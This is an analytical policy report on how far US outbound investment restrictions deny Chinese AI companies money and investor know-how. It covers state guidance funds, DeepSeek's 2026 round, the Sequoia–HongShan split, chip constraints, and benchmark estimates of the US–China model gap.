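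These totals are far larger than anything Americans invested, but they overstate the money available to AI start-ups. Guidance funds also pay for chip plants, biotechnology and infrastructure, and they often raise less than they plan. Arnold told the commission that, as of early 2020, they had raised 4.76 trillion yuan against a target of 11 trillion, and that many left money in the bank because they found too few suitable companies.

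It is also unclear how much of the state money is a response to American withdrawal. Beijing had named AI as a priority in 2017, when plenty of American money was still arriving, and some of the 140 deals would surely have happened with American investors present. Wang argues that US restrictions sped up Chinese spending, and points out that Beijing set up its AI fund days after Washington tightened export controls on chips, but a government seldom organizes an $8 billion fund within days. Arnold suspected that subsidized state money had itself displaced foreign investors in some cases.

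State money did not make up for the whole decline at first. Chinese AI firms raised $10.5 billion in 2025, less than half of the $23.3 billion raised in 2021. Early-stage investment fell by an even larger share, from $10.4 billion to $3.3 billion. Chinese investors were pulling back too, so these declines don't show that replacement failed. Between 2021 and 2022, the value of AI deals without an American participant fell from about $14.8 billion to $9.5 billion (calculated by subtracting one column of the table from the other). Chinese private investors faced the same crackdown and closed stock markets. For about three years, though, an AI founder in China who lost a prospective American investor was looking for a substitute in a shrinking market.

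Chinese AI firms raised $9.1 billion in the first 102 days of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025. Start-ups across all sectors in Greater China raised $46.8 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and the second quarter was the strongest in over six years, according to DealStreetAsia's *Startup funding in Greater China in H1 surpasses all of 2025* (2026).

Foreign investors took part in this recovery. Deals with a non-domestic investor made up 3.7% of Chinese AI deal value in 2023, 7.1% in 2025 and 21.6% in early 2026. Across all sectors the share reached 47.7% by June 2026, close to Wang's figure for 2018, though Tan and colleagues attribute this to a few very large rounds. PitchBook's published totals don't separate Americans from other foreigners. Investors from the Gulf or Southeast Asia may have replaced the Americans, as Navas and Gao expected in 2023. Or Americans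 may still be investing legally in firms below the prohibition thresholds, in which case the current rules block less American money than they appear to.

These shares are unstable. Tng and George put the non-domestic share of AI deal value at 9–10% at its peak, between 2018 and 2021. But dividing the older PitchBook note's figures by the newer totals implies that Americans alone took part in deals making up 36% of AI deal value in 2021. The most likely reason for the gap is that the newer note treats the Chinese offices of foreign firms as domestic. The definition of an AI deal is also loose. Tng and George's list of the largest deals includes a $1.5 billion round for the electric car maker AVATR, about 14% of their total for 2024.

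### The terms of Chinese money

Money from a Chinese fund may be worth less to a founder than the same amount from an American one. Wang reports that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals contain a redemption clause, which requires the company to buy back the investor's shares with interest if it misses a target, such as a listing date. In roughly two-thirds of cases, the founder is personally liable. Funds have begun to enforce these clauses by pursuing founders' personal assets and putting those who can't pay on a national debtor blacklist.

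State money brings further conditions. Local officials often require a company to invest part of the money in their region, and because they change posts every three to five years, they prefer projects that show results before they leave. A guidance fund may promise to wait 15 or 20 years, but its money reaches start-ups through regional and private funds, whose investors may want their return in three to five. Founders with such deadlines have reason to avoid slow research. Navas and Gao observed that Chinese fund managers historically preferred American limited partners, partly because the Americans wanted only a financial return.

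The formula can account for this by discounting replacement money. In the example above, other investors replaced 75% of the lost $2 billion. If each replacement dollar were worth only 80 cents to the firm because of its terms, effective replacement would fall to 60%, and net denial would rise from $500 million to $800 million. The 80-cent figure is hypothetical, since nobody has measured how much founders would pay to avoid these clauses, but the example shows that the terms of replacement money can matter as much as the amount.

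### DeepSeek's first outside round

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou lab whose cheap and powerful model startled American investors in early 2025, took no outside money for years. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, made his fortune with a hedge fund. When the company sought investors in spring 2026, early accounts said the state was taking over the round. Lazarus (2026), in *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, named a government chip fund known as the Big Fund as the lead investor.

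The round closed in June on different terms. DeepSeek raised more than $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Liang put in about $3 billion, the largest contribution. The national AI fund had planned to lead the round but invested only about $150 million, or 2% of the total. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* reported that Tencent was considering investing 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL 5 billion, which would make them the largest outside backers.

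Liang required most investors to put their money into a partnership he manages, accept a five-year lock-up and give up any vote. Only the state AI fund kept voting rights and the freedom to sell.

The deal is strong evidence that a leading Chinese lab can raise billions of dollars at home. It is weaker evidence that Chinese money can replace American money, since DeepSeek had no American backers. It is also a poor guide to ordinary start-ups, because investors competed to fund Liang without getting a vote, while other founders were signing clauses that put their own savings at risk. If American money is hard to replace anywhere, it will be at young companies that Chinese investors have not yet singled out. The proposed rules would extend the ban to many of these companies.

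Robotics is probably an exception. After the industry ministry named humanoid robots a priority in November 2023, local governments set up funds for them, and start-ups making robots and other AI-driven machines raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) in the first nine months of 2025. Unitree, a robot maker that had been little known for years, quickly raised nearly 1 billion yuan from investors including the delivery company Meituan, Shenzhen Capital Group and a state-backed internet fund. Such companies will easily replace American investors who are barred from buying their shares, but a small firm writing accounting software, which no ministry has promoted, may find it much harder to do so.

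### Beijing's own restriction

Lazarus reports that in late April 2026 China's top economic planning body quietly told Moonshot, ByteDance and another model developer, StepFun, not to accept American capital in funding rounds without explicit government clearance. Meta's purchase of Manus had reportedly made officials worry about losing control of important firms. Moonshot was then raising $1 billion at an $18 billion valuation.

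When both governments restrict the same deal, the US rules deny only the money that Beijing would have allowed. Suppose American funds would invest $300 million in Moonshot if neither government objected, and Beijing would approve $100 million of it. The US rules then deny Moonshot at most $100 million, and Beijing's policy accounts for the other $200 million. Someone who compared Moonshot's American funding before and after the proposed ban took effect would probably attribute to the US rules a loss that Beijing had caused.

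The overlap may be temporary. Beijing could approve most requests, or drop the policy if relations improved, and the American rules would then matter again. The reported instruction also named three large firms. If Chinese officials leave smaller start-ups alone, most of the added effect of the proposed rules will fall on those start-ups.

The instruction is also indirect evidence about whether American money can be replaced. Chinese officials know more than outsiders about how badly these companies need money, and they were willing to make American investment harder to obtain. They may have thought Chinese investors could replace American ones, or they may have cared more about control than funding. Either way, they didn't regard American capital as essential to their leading AI firms.

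### Money that still flows through listed shares

In January 2026, four Chinese AI companies listed in Hong Kong within eight days and raised a combined $2.4 billion. Two of them, Zhipu and MiniMax, develop large models, and the other two, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX, design AI chips. Tng and George found that exits by Chinese AI firms had reached $25.9 billion for the year by 12 April, compared with $19.6 billion in all of 2025. Stock market listings accounted for most of the 2026 value. Exit value measures what the companies were worth when their investors could sell, so it is far larger than the cash the firms received.

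Once such shares trade, Americans may buy them under both the current and the proposed rules, provided they get no special rights. Luong (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, counted 252 Chinese companies on the three largest US exchanges as of 2023, though most are not AI companies. Nobody has published how much of the newly listed AI firms Americans own, so it isn't possible to say whether their stock purchases have made up for the private investments they may no longer make.

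The exemption for listed shares probably lets little extra money reach Chinese AI firms, since most purchases of listed shares bring the company no cash, although a higher share price helps it raise more later. Bauerle Danzman argued that barring passive investment would do the least to slow China, because money is fungible and stock markets outside the United States were worth about $62.8 trillion. If Americans sold their shares, other buyers would take them at a slightly lower price. In an informal review in 2021, Arnold found that foreigners held only a small minority of the shares of important AI companies listed in mainland China.

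Investors are also selling old private stakes. In 2026 HongShan (HSG) closed a $3 billion fund anchored by part of its stake in ByteDance, in a deal that reportedly valued the company at $350–370 billion. This kind of fund buys shares from an older fund run by the same manager, which lets the original limited partners cash out and new ones invest. ByteDance gets no cash from the sale, but investors will be more willing to back the next firm if they see that they can sell such stakes.

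### Is capital the limiting factor?

Arnold testified in 2021 that capital, and American capital in particular, was "not currently a limiting factor" in China's technology industry. He thought Chinese firms depended more on foreign expertise. Wang reached a similar conclusion in 2026, after the withdrawal. She thinks the US outbound rule may slow Chinese AI slightly, but that the supply of funding is "not the binding constraint". China has too many AI companies selling similar products, so she recommends that other countries limit those companies' access to foreign customers.

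Arnold testified in the year Chinese AI investment peaked, so he couldn't address what happened in the lean years that followed. Wang wrote after the state had stepped in. She says that in the years between, private Chinese investors were "in no position to fill the gap" when foreigners retreated, and that venture fundraising in 2024 was the lowest in almost a decade.

Pottinger (2024), a former deputy national security adviser, makes the strongest claim for the importance of American money. He told Congress that American know-how and capital were the "seeds and fertilizer" of China's military power. This is partly plausible as history. Dollar funds backed Baidu, Meituan and ByteDance when Chinese venture capital was young, and Navas and Gao credit them with speeding up the growth of the Chinese internet industry. But even if Chinese firms needed American money in 2005, they may not need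 it in 2026. Pottinger also groups money with know-how, so his claim doesn't show how much the money alone mattered.

Comparing the two countries gives better evidence of scarcity. Chinese AI firms attracted $13.9 billion of venture capital in 2025 and American ones $194 billion, according to the OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026). American labs can raise several times as much in one round as DeepSeek raised, and a Chinese lab could certainly use more money. But the OECD also found that investors based in China put $17.2 billion into AI firms worldwide that year, more than Chinese AI firms received from all investors, so Chinese venture capital for AI was not scarce enough to keep all of it in China.

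An extra dollar also buys less when a lab can't spend it on the best chips, so export controls make the investment ban less important for the largest labs. Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* cites a Beijing-based analyst who sees no reason for DeepSeek to match its American rivals' computing budgets while export controls keep it from buying the hardware they use. If Chinese factories made many more good chips, or if Washington relaxed the controls, Chinese labs could put more money to use, and the investment ban would hurt them more than it does now.

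The 2020 peak in American investment gives a rough upper limit on net denial. That year Americans took part in AI rounds worth $9.9 billion, the highest figure in Navas and Gao's series. If they supplied a third of that money, they invested about $3.3 billion. If they would have invested the same amount in 2025 without the ban, and nobody replaced any of it, net denial would be $3.3 billion, almost a third of what Chinese AI firms raised that year. If other investors replaced half, it would be about $1.7 billion. Both figures are likely too high for 2025, because many Americans had left for other reasons, but renewed interest in Chinese AI could push gross denial above $3.3 billion in 2026 or 2027. By comparison, DeepSeek's investors, including its founder, put $7.4 billion into that one company in June 2026.

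## What American investors supply besides money

Chinese investors can replace much of the money that the US rules deny to Chinese AI firms, so the case for restriction depends heavily on American investors' know-how. This know-how is more commercial than technical. An American venture fund knows how to staff, finance, market and list a company, but seldom how to train a model or design a chip. Chinese founders who lack that technical knowledge usually hire engineers. Investors' know-how has five main parts.

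| Part | What the investor does | Does it require owning shares? |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Coaches founders on strategy, budgets and layoffs | No, because consultants sell it, though a director knows more about the company than a consultant does |
| Recruitment | Finds executives and persuades them to join | No, because recruiters do it for a fee |
| Introductions | Puts founders in touch with customers and other investors | No, though people take an introduction more seriously from someone with money in the company |
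| Credibility | Risks money and reputation on the company, which others read as a sign of quality | Yes |
| Stock listing | Helps choose an exchange, prepare the accounts and hire bankers | No, because banks, law firms and accountants do most of the work for fees |

An investment gives a start-up credibility because the investor loses money if its judgment is wrong, so nobody can supply that credibility for a fee. Luong gave the example of Intel Capital, whose investment in the Chinese AI chip company Easy Tech raised the company's profile and led a state-backed venture firm in Zhuhai to invest too. The formula for net denial treats other investors only as substitutes for Americans, so it understates the loss to a start-up that needed an American name to attract anyone else. A lab as famous as DeepSeek would lose almost nothing from the lack of an American name.

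An American can in principle supply the other four parts by contract. According to the National Law Review, the Treasury indicates that consulting, licensing and procurement contracts generally fall outside the program. That comment was about drug companies, but the rules depend on the type of deal, so it should also hold for AI. Export controls may still forbid some technical help.

A ban on owning shares removes most of an investor's motive to help a start-up. Suppose a fund owns 20% of a start-up worth $100 million, and one of the fund's partners spends a month finding a customer whose contract raises the start-up's value by $10 million. The fund's stake gains $2 million. Without shares, the partner would have to charge the start-up for the work, and few venture partners sell their time that way.

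### The Select Committee's investigation

The most detailed public account of this help is the House Select Committee on the CCP's *The CCP's Investors*, published in February 2024. It covers the five venture firms named earlier, all of which had large holdings in Chinese AI or chip companies. The firms identified their investments in the two sectors and gave the Committee details of a selected subset, including internal investment memos. The Committee also interviewed senior executives at several of the firms and used company websites, press reports and earlier interviews. It counted at least $3 billion invested in companies it linked to the Chinese military, human rights abuses or Beijing's chip ambitions.

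Under know-how, the Committee described four kinds of help, the first of which was with expansion abroad. A GGV managing partner said in 2021 that the firm had a more global team than most Chinese investors and could call on partners in other regions at any time. One of GGV's companies said that the firm's American partners brought Chinese start-ups to Silicon Valley and connected them with resources there. After Washington began investigating TikTok in 2020, Sequoia partner Doug Leone reportedly pressed officials for a solution that would keep the app running in the United States, which a Chinese fund would have struggled to do for ByteDance.

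The best example of an investor who gave advice is Lip-Bu Tan, the founder of Walden and a former chief executive of Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design software. Tan sat on the boards of SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, and AMEC, which makes chip-making equipment, including when each company listed its shares. Tan says he advised AMEC on strategy and team building, introduced new shareholders and partners, and helped it find customers. Few venture investors have that much technical background, so his case is a poor guide to what an ordinary fund contributes.

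The evidence on hiring is more general. Walden told the Committee that it "often assists its portfolio companies with identifying talent", and GGV said that its support staff helped companies with recruiting, business development and marketing. On credibility, the Committee quoted research finding that companies with a foreign venture investor were more likely to list abroad and to have prestigious lawyers, bankers and accountants.

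The Committee showed that American investors offered this help and that some Chinese companies took it, but it had much less evidence that the help affected the companies' performance. Several of its quotations come from investors promoting their own services, and a GGV partner who called himself "a part time therapist" to founders was talking about venture capitalists in general. The best-documented cases are chip companies that Walden first backed about two decades ago, when China had far fewer experienced managers than it has now.

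The Committee is also a political body that wanted and recommended tighter restrictions. It chose companies for their ties to the Chinese state and did not compare them with similar companies that had no American investor, so it could not support its claim that American investment was "critical" to their early growth. The Committee said its findings understate the flow of American money and expertise. This is plausible for the money, since it studied only five firms. GSR would not give exact amounts for some deals, citing Chinese data rules, and another firm said its staff in China were "scared to death" of handing over basic fund information. But a larger total would not show how much the advice was worth.

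The $3 billion also includes renminbi funds, although Sequoia told the Committee that its own had no American limited partners. The Committee counted these funds because they often shared managers, contacts and a brand name with the dollar funds. That makes sense for know-how, but the overlap also means that some Chinese companies were getting American-linked advice along with Chinese money.

### Choosing good firms or improving them

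Companies with well-known investors tend to do better, but well-known investors get to choose among the best companies. Suppose 30 of every 100 companies with a well-known investor eventually list their shares, compared with 15 of every 100 with a little-known one. If 25 of those 30 would have listed even with a little-known investor, the choice of companies explains 10 points of the gap and the investor's help explains the other 5.

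Morten Sørensen's *How Smart Is Smart Money?* (2007) estimated roughly that split for American venture capital. It modeled investment as a matching market, in which the companies an investor ends up with depend partly on which other companies and investors are looking for partners at the time. These other participants affect who gets matched with whom but should not affect how a company performs afterwards, so they help separate investors' choice of companies from their influence on them. Both effects were significant, and choice accounted for almost twice as much of the difference in listing rates as influence did.

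Shai Bernstein, Xavier Giroud and Richard Townsend (2016) isolated the effect of investors' help more directly in *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*. They studied new airline routes that shortened the trip between American venture investors and companies they had already backed. The companies then produced about 3% more patents and were about one percentage point more likely to go public. Better selection could not explain these gains, because the investors had chosen the companies before the routes opened. The gains are modest, but they reflect only the effect of easier travel, not the help investors were already giving.

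Both studies compare American investors with other American investors or with themselves, but the dispute over China depends on how an American fund compares with the Chinese fund that would replace it. In *Foreign VCs and Venture Success* (2013), Mark Humphery-Jenner and Jo-Ann Suchard found that a foreign investor did not by itself make a Chinese company more likely to reach a successful exit, and that the result depended on the investor's characteristics and strategy. This is evidence against assuming that an American fund is worth more simply because it is American, although the companies studied raised their money long before the current AI boom.

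The research the Committee quoted seems to show a larger benefit, at least for listing abroad. But dollar funds have good reason to pick companies that already plan to list abroad, because a foreign listing lets the funds sell their shares for dollars. The investor may therefore have been attracted by the plan to list rather than have caused the listing.

*Social capital at venture capital firms and their financial performance* (2018) tested whether better-connected Chinese venture firms earned better results. It found a weak correlation and concluded that the firms lacked mature networks. Supporters of restriction could take this to mean that American contacts were scarce in China and hard to replace. Critics could reply that contacts did little for investors there. The study doesn't show which reading is right, because it measured the results of the investors and not of the companies they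 backed.

The 2021 review *Financing Entrepreneurship and Innovation in China* reports that some venture firms keep outperforming others, partly through skill and partly through access to better deals. It also reports that researchers have paid less attention to what the investment is worth to the entrepreneur. Estimating how much know-how a ban denies entrepreneurs would require that figure.

### Is know-how scarcer than money?

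Beijing can order a state fund to invest in AI, but the fund's managers may lack contacts at foreign companies or experience of building a business. Arnold testified that local officials often put inexperienced and overly cautious bureaucrats in charge of government guidance funds, and that China had a shortage of people who could manage them. If state funds replace American ones, a start-up may get as much money but much less help.

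Arnold thought Chinese firms needed foreign expertise more than foreign capital. Supporters could also cite this view, but he was talking mostly about technical expertise. His examples were chip companies that recruited experienced engineers and managers from Taiwan, and Chinese-born researchers who returned after studying or working in the United States. An investment ban doesn't stop engineers from changing jobs, and Arnold thought measures aimed at the movement of people and expertise were more likely to have an effect than measures aimed mainly at capital.

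Much American know-how has already reached China. The Committee itself wrote that "this bell cannot be unrung", referring to decades of American investment. It also cited Anton Malkin, who studies Chinese venture capital and found that foreign funds originally supplied the industry's expertise. A founder in Shenzhen can learn how to set up a sales team from a Chinese investor who has done it several times.

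Advice on budgets or hiring changes little from year to year, so China keeps most of what it learned from American investors. Contacts go out of date as people change jobs, and an American fund's endorsement in 2015 does nothing for a company founded in 2026. A ban today can therefore still deny Chinese start-ups new introductions and endorsements. These matter most to companies that want foreign customers or investors, and the Chinese military does not need a start-up to have either.

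Returning engineers and published research bring knowledge to China without American investors. Luong found foreign co-authors on about half the English-language papers that leading Chinese technology companies published over five years. She notes that the true share is probably lower, because her data left out most papers published only in Chinese. The U.S. Treasury also did not intend its rules to cover research collaborations between universities. These channels weaken the claim that venture investors are an important source of technical knowledge. They weaken the argument about commercial know-how less, because companies can't get introductions to customers from published research, although an engineer who spent ten years at an American company may be able to provide them.

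### The Sequoia split

Sequoia Capital, one of the best-known American venture firms, set up Sequoia Capital China with local partners in 2005. The Chinese arm raised money from American limited partners and some of Sequoia's American staff. The two businesses shared profits, contacts and some back-office work. Neil Shen, the head of the Chinese arm, also helped lead the parent firm. In summer 2023 Sequoia announced that it would split off the Chinese business, which is now called HongShan.

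After the split from their American parent, HongShan's partners kept their 18 years of experience in backing Chinese companies. They still knew the Chinese executives a start-up might want to hire, and they could still arrange a Hong Kong listing through the same banks. In the airline study, companies gained when their investors could visit more easily. The investor who visited a company in Beijing was usually a partner living in China, and those partners stayed with HongShan.

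When HongShan split from Sequoia, it lost the Sequoia name and a formal tie to colleagues in California. Both could matter to a Chinese start-up that wants American customers. Partners at the two firms can still call each other, but Sequoia no longer shares in the profit when an introduction succeeds. The Committee thought the split would probably reduce the flow of American expertise to Chinese companies, and called it a step in the right direction. But it worried that HongShan might invest more in Silicon Valley start-ups, which would give the firm new American contacts and insight into American technology.

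The Committee was less confident that the split would cut off American money. As of 2023, Americans were still the largest source of capital for the Chinese arm, HongShan, and the split did not stop them from investing in it. Their stakes are now subject to the rules on foreign funds, but HongShan can still invest Chinese or Gulf money in an AI company and give the founder the same advice as before.

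HongShan is a difficult case for supporters of the ban. If American know-how consists mainly of skills, China's leading venture firms already have them, and keeping American funds out of a deal denies the start-up little. Supporters have a better argument if know-how consists mainly of current contacts and a trusted name, because HongShan's contacts and reputation may weaken over time. Researchers could test this by comparing the companies HongShan backed before and after it split from its American parent with those backed by Chinese firms that never had one. The comparison would be rough, since the split came just after a collapse in Chinese listings and just before a boom in AI.

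GGV Capital also separated its Chinese and American businesses in 2023, shortly after the Committee announced its investigation. In 2014, a GGV partner had said the firm was "considered a local firm" in China, where about half its partners reportedly worked. When a firm like that splits, much of its experience with Chinese start-ups is likely to stay in China.

### How the rules reach people

Restrictions on American funds would do little to stop the transfer of know-how if an American could make the same investments from a job at a foreign fund. The current rules therefore also bar Americans from "knowingly directing" a foreign fund's prohibited deals. The Treasury counts an American as directing a deal if they have the authority to make or substantially take part in the fund's decisions, as an officer or director does, and use that authority to direct or approve the deal. The draft rules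 also named senior advisers, but the Treasury removed them after commenters objected that the term was unclear and that advisers usually can't approve a deal.

An American partner who steps aside from a deal is protected only if they do not vote, make a recommendation, work on the deal documents or take part in negotiations with the company. If there is a violation, the Treasury penalizes the American, not the foreign fund.

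The rule does not cover how the fund manages its investment after the deal closes. The Treasury also said that approving a company's annual budget, staffing or purchases is unlikely to count as directing a prohibited deal. If an American partner steps aside while colleagues at a Singapore fund buy 15% of a Chinese AI company, the rule would not stop the partner from coaching the founder, finding a head of sales and introducing customers a month later. Investors do most of this work after they invest, so Americans who are kept from choosing the company can still help build it.

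The restrictions still have some effect, because an American partner who must step aside from every restricted deal is less useful to a fund that specializes in Chinese AI, and the fund may prefer to hire someone else. The partner would also have to step aside again whenever the fund invested more in the same company.

The proposed rules would extend the ban on directing deals to include deals that Americans must report, according to Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026). This would matter mostly for chips, because the proposal has no reportable category for AI. The wider ban itself would affect AI more, because Americans at foreign funds would have to step aside from covered deals with any Chinese AI developer, including start-ups they may now back freely.

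American firms have less freedom than individual Americans. If an American firm is the investment adviser to a foreign fund, the Treasury treats the firm as the fund's parent, so the firm has the same duty to prevent prohibited deals by the fund as by foreign businesses it controls. Dechert reports that the Treasury is considering whether to treat some sub-advisers, firms that an adviser hires to handle part of a fund's investments, the same way.

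## Whether losing American investment slows Chinese AI and its military use

Even if the rules leave a Chinese company with less money or help than it would otherwise have had, they delay the Chinese army only if three more things are true. The company must develop its products more slowly, this must delay China's national frontier (the best AI it has at any moment), and the army must have been waiting for that AI.

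A researcher would need different evidence to test whether losing American investment slows a Chinese company, China's AI frontier, and the army's use of AI. For the company, they would compare the product dates of similar start-ups, some of which lost an American investor while others never had one. For the national frontier, they would need a record of which Chinese labs led and how closely the others followed. For the army, they would need dated records of contracts and of systems in service, which might show whether military projects had stalled for lack of better AI.

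Losing American investment can delay a Chinese lab by more than it delays China as a whole. Suppose one lab would release China's best model in March and a rival would match it in May. If the first lab loses its American investors and releases in July instead, China still has an equally good model in May, so the company's four-month delay sets the country back only two months. The effect on the army depends on when it starts new software projects. If it starts them every January, a delay from March to May makes no difference, but a delay from December to February sets it back a year. Over all possible release dates, the army's average delay is still two months, because a two-month delay has a one-in-six chance of setting it back twelve.

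### Money and computing power

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits output. If a lab can pay to rent 20,000 advanced chips but can get only 10,000, another $100 million won't help it finish its model sooner, and losing $100 million may not delay the model. If the lab can get 20,000 chips but can pay for only 10,000, losing $100 million delays the model immediately.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that computing power is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. In 2025 the American lab Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined. But Zhipu, whose revenue that year was only $105 million, may have bought little computing power because it lacked cash, because it couldn't get the chips, or both.

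Events in 2026 help to separate the effect of losing investment from the effect of losing chips. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong in January at a market value of $7 billion. By July it was worth $65 billion, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. At that value, Z.ai could raise a lot of cash by selling new shares, and it was planning a second listing in Shanghai. Yet by November it had reportedly pushed back its releases because it had less access to advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which cites Reuters.

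Chinese labs had been renting Nvidia chips in data centers elsewhere in Asia, and the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on such rentals. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2026 that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. The delay would grow with each release, since a lab that went from one major model every six months to one a year would release its next model six months late and the one after that a year late.

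The Moonshot figure is a worst-case forecast for one lab, and the people behind it may have wanted to influence the debate over chip controls. Other labs might also fill the gap, and DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips. Even after a large reduction for these doubts, the figure is much larger than the slight effect Wang thought the investment rules might have.

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, also points to chips in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. She considers whether China's engineers, electricity or data could bring it level with the United States, and concludes that the volume of advanced chips and memory still limits China's computing power and that cheap electricity can't make up for the shortage.

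More money could still help Chinese labs hire. Qian estimates that pay at leading Chinese labs is about an eighth of the American level, and that DeepSeek's staff at the end of 2025 was a twentieth the size of Anthropic's. But Qian thinks researchers also avoid Chinese labs because they would have too little computing power for their experiments. Money may matter more over a longer period. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls the long-term course of open models "more of an economics question rather than an ability one". If that is right, a lab that can't raise money for several years may stop competing even if it has enough chips today.

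### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Most estimates of the gap between the two countries ask how long ago an American model performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. CAISI (2026) did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro with nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, in five fields that included software engineering and mathematics. Its method comes from the statistics of school exams. It assumes that each model has a capability θ, that each task has a difficulty δ, and that the chance of the model solving the task is

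p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fitted θ to the results and put it on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

Others use different tests or different pairs of models. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking and related tasks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with proprietary ones, which customers can use but not download. He takes an open-weight model's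 score and counts the days since a proprietary model first reached it. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so his figure for the leading one is also an estimate of the gap between China and the United States.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and proprietary models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
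| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot | 64 days on 4 November 2026, 93 days on 3 December |

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind, but it did worse on the private benchmarks in CAISI's suite. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. A lab can tune its model to tests it has seen, so the private figures are probably more reliable.

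The gap also varies by capability. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on a general index in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the leading models on cyber tasks, which matter more to an army than most of what a general index measures.

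The gap between American and Chinese models can change a great deal while the investment rules stay the same. Kimi K3 had dropped from third place to ninth by September because American labs had released newer models. On 23 October, the day Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, against a top score of 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Five weeks later, after Artificial Analysis had changed its method and Anthropic had released a stronger model, Tom's Hardware reported 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for the American leader. On another benchmark, the American lead shrank from 15% early in 2026 to 3% by October (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026).

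The same US investment rules were in force on all these dates, so a change in the rules does not explain why the gap narrowed or widened. The rules might still have slowed Chinese labs gradually. But reasonable methods give estimates of the gap that differ by several months, so these figures would not reveal a delay of a month or two.

### Chinese progress while foreign investors left

Chinese models kept improving after 2018 even as foreign investors withdrew. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the gap with the United States had not changed much over time. One could treat these years as a natural experiment, in which events rather than researchers caused the change. The simplest reading is that Chinese labs did not need the foreign money.

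The loss of American investment is a poor experiment because it has no comparison group. Most of China lost its American investors at about the same time, and several other things also changed in these years.

Some other developments helped Chinese labs and could therefore hide harm from the loss of investment. ChatGPT's success after November 2022 set off a worldwide rush into language models and gave Chinese companies and officials a strong reason to spend on them. Chinese labs also received state money. Companies that had raised American money before 2022 kept the cash and what they had learned, so any harm from the withdrawal may take years to appear.

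Chinese labs also learned from American ones without needing an investor. One way is distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI estimates, from patchy evidence, that this can cut the computing power a lab needs several-fold, though probably not ten-fold. In September 2026 three US agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale, according to The Korea Times. Chinese labs also copy ideas. Several built reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, within months of OpenAI's first one.

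Other changes also held Chinese labs back, and a researcher could mistake their effects for those of lost American investment. Washington restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits in 2023 and 2024. Beijing's crackdown on internet companies drove away Chinese investors as well as American ones. Meanwhile, American labs raised far more money than before, which could have widened the gap between the two countries' labs even if nothing had changed in China.

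The chip controls may also have changed what Chinese developers worked on. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, tracked how often developers copied public code for language models to modify it. Around major US policy events, the weekly rate rose by 0.143 copies per repository for Chinese-linked code and by 0.012 for American-linked code. After 2022, Chinese research also shifted toward methods that save computing power. Jin and colleagues present this as an association, and they studied chip controls, not investment rules. But if the controls pushed Chinese labs toward efficiency, some of the progress made while foreign investors were leaving was a response to the chip shortage.

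The record can't show how much the loss of American investment mattered, because other large influences both sped up and slowed Chinese AI. It does count against the strongest version of the case for restriction, that Chinese AI could not advance without American investors.

### American-backed companies and the Chinese military

The House Select Committee's total of at least $3 billion covers companies with quite different links to the Chinese state. GGV, for example, invested in Megvii, a facial-recognition company that the Commerce Department put on its Entity List in 2019 for its alleged part in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Megvii objected to the listing. Sequoia's Chinese arm backed 4Paradigm, which sells software for building prediction systems. The department added 4Paradigm to the list in 2023 over alleged support for China's military modernization.

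These cases show that Americans owned shares in companies that the US government later considered dangerous. They don't show that the companies would have built less, or taken longer, with Chinese investors. They also do little to justify the wider ban, because the current rules already prohibit AI deals that would otherwise only have to be reported if the company is on the Entity List.

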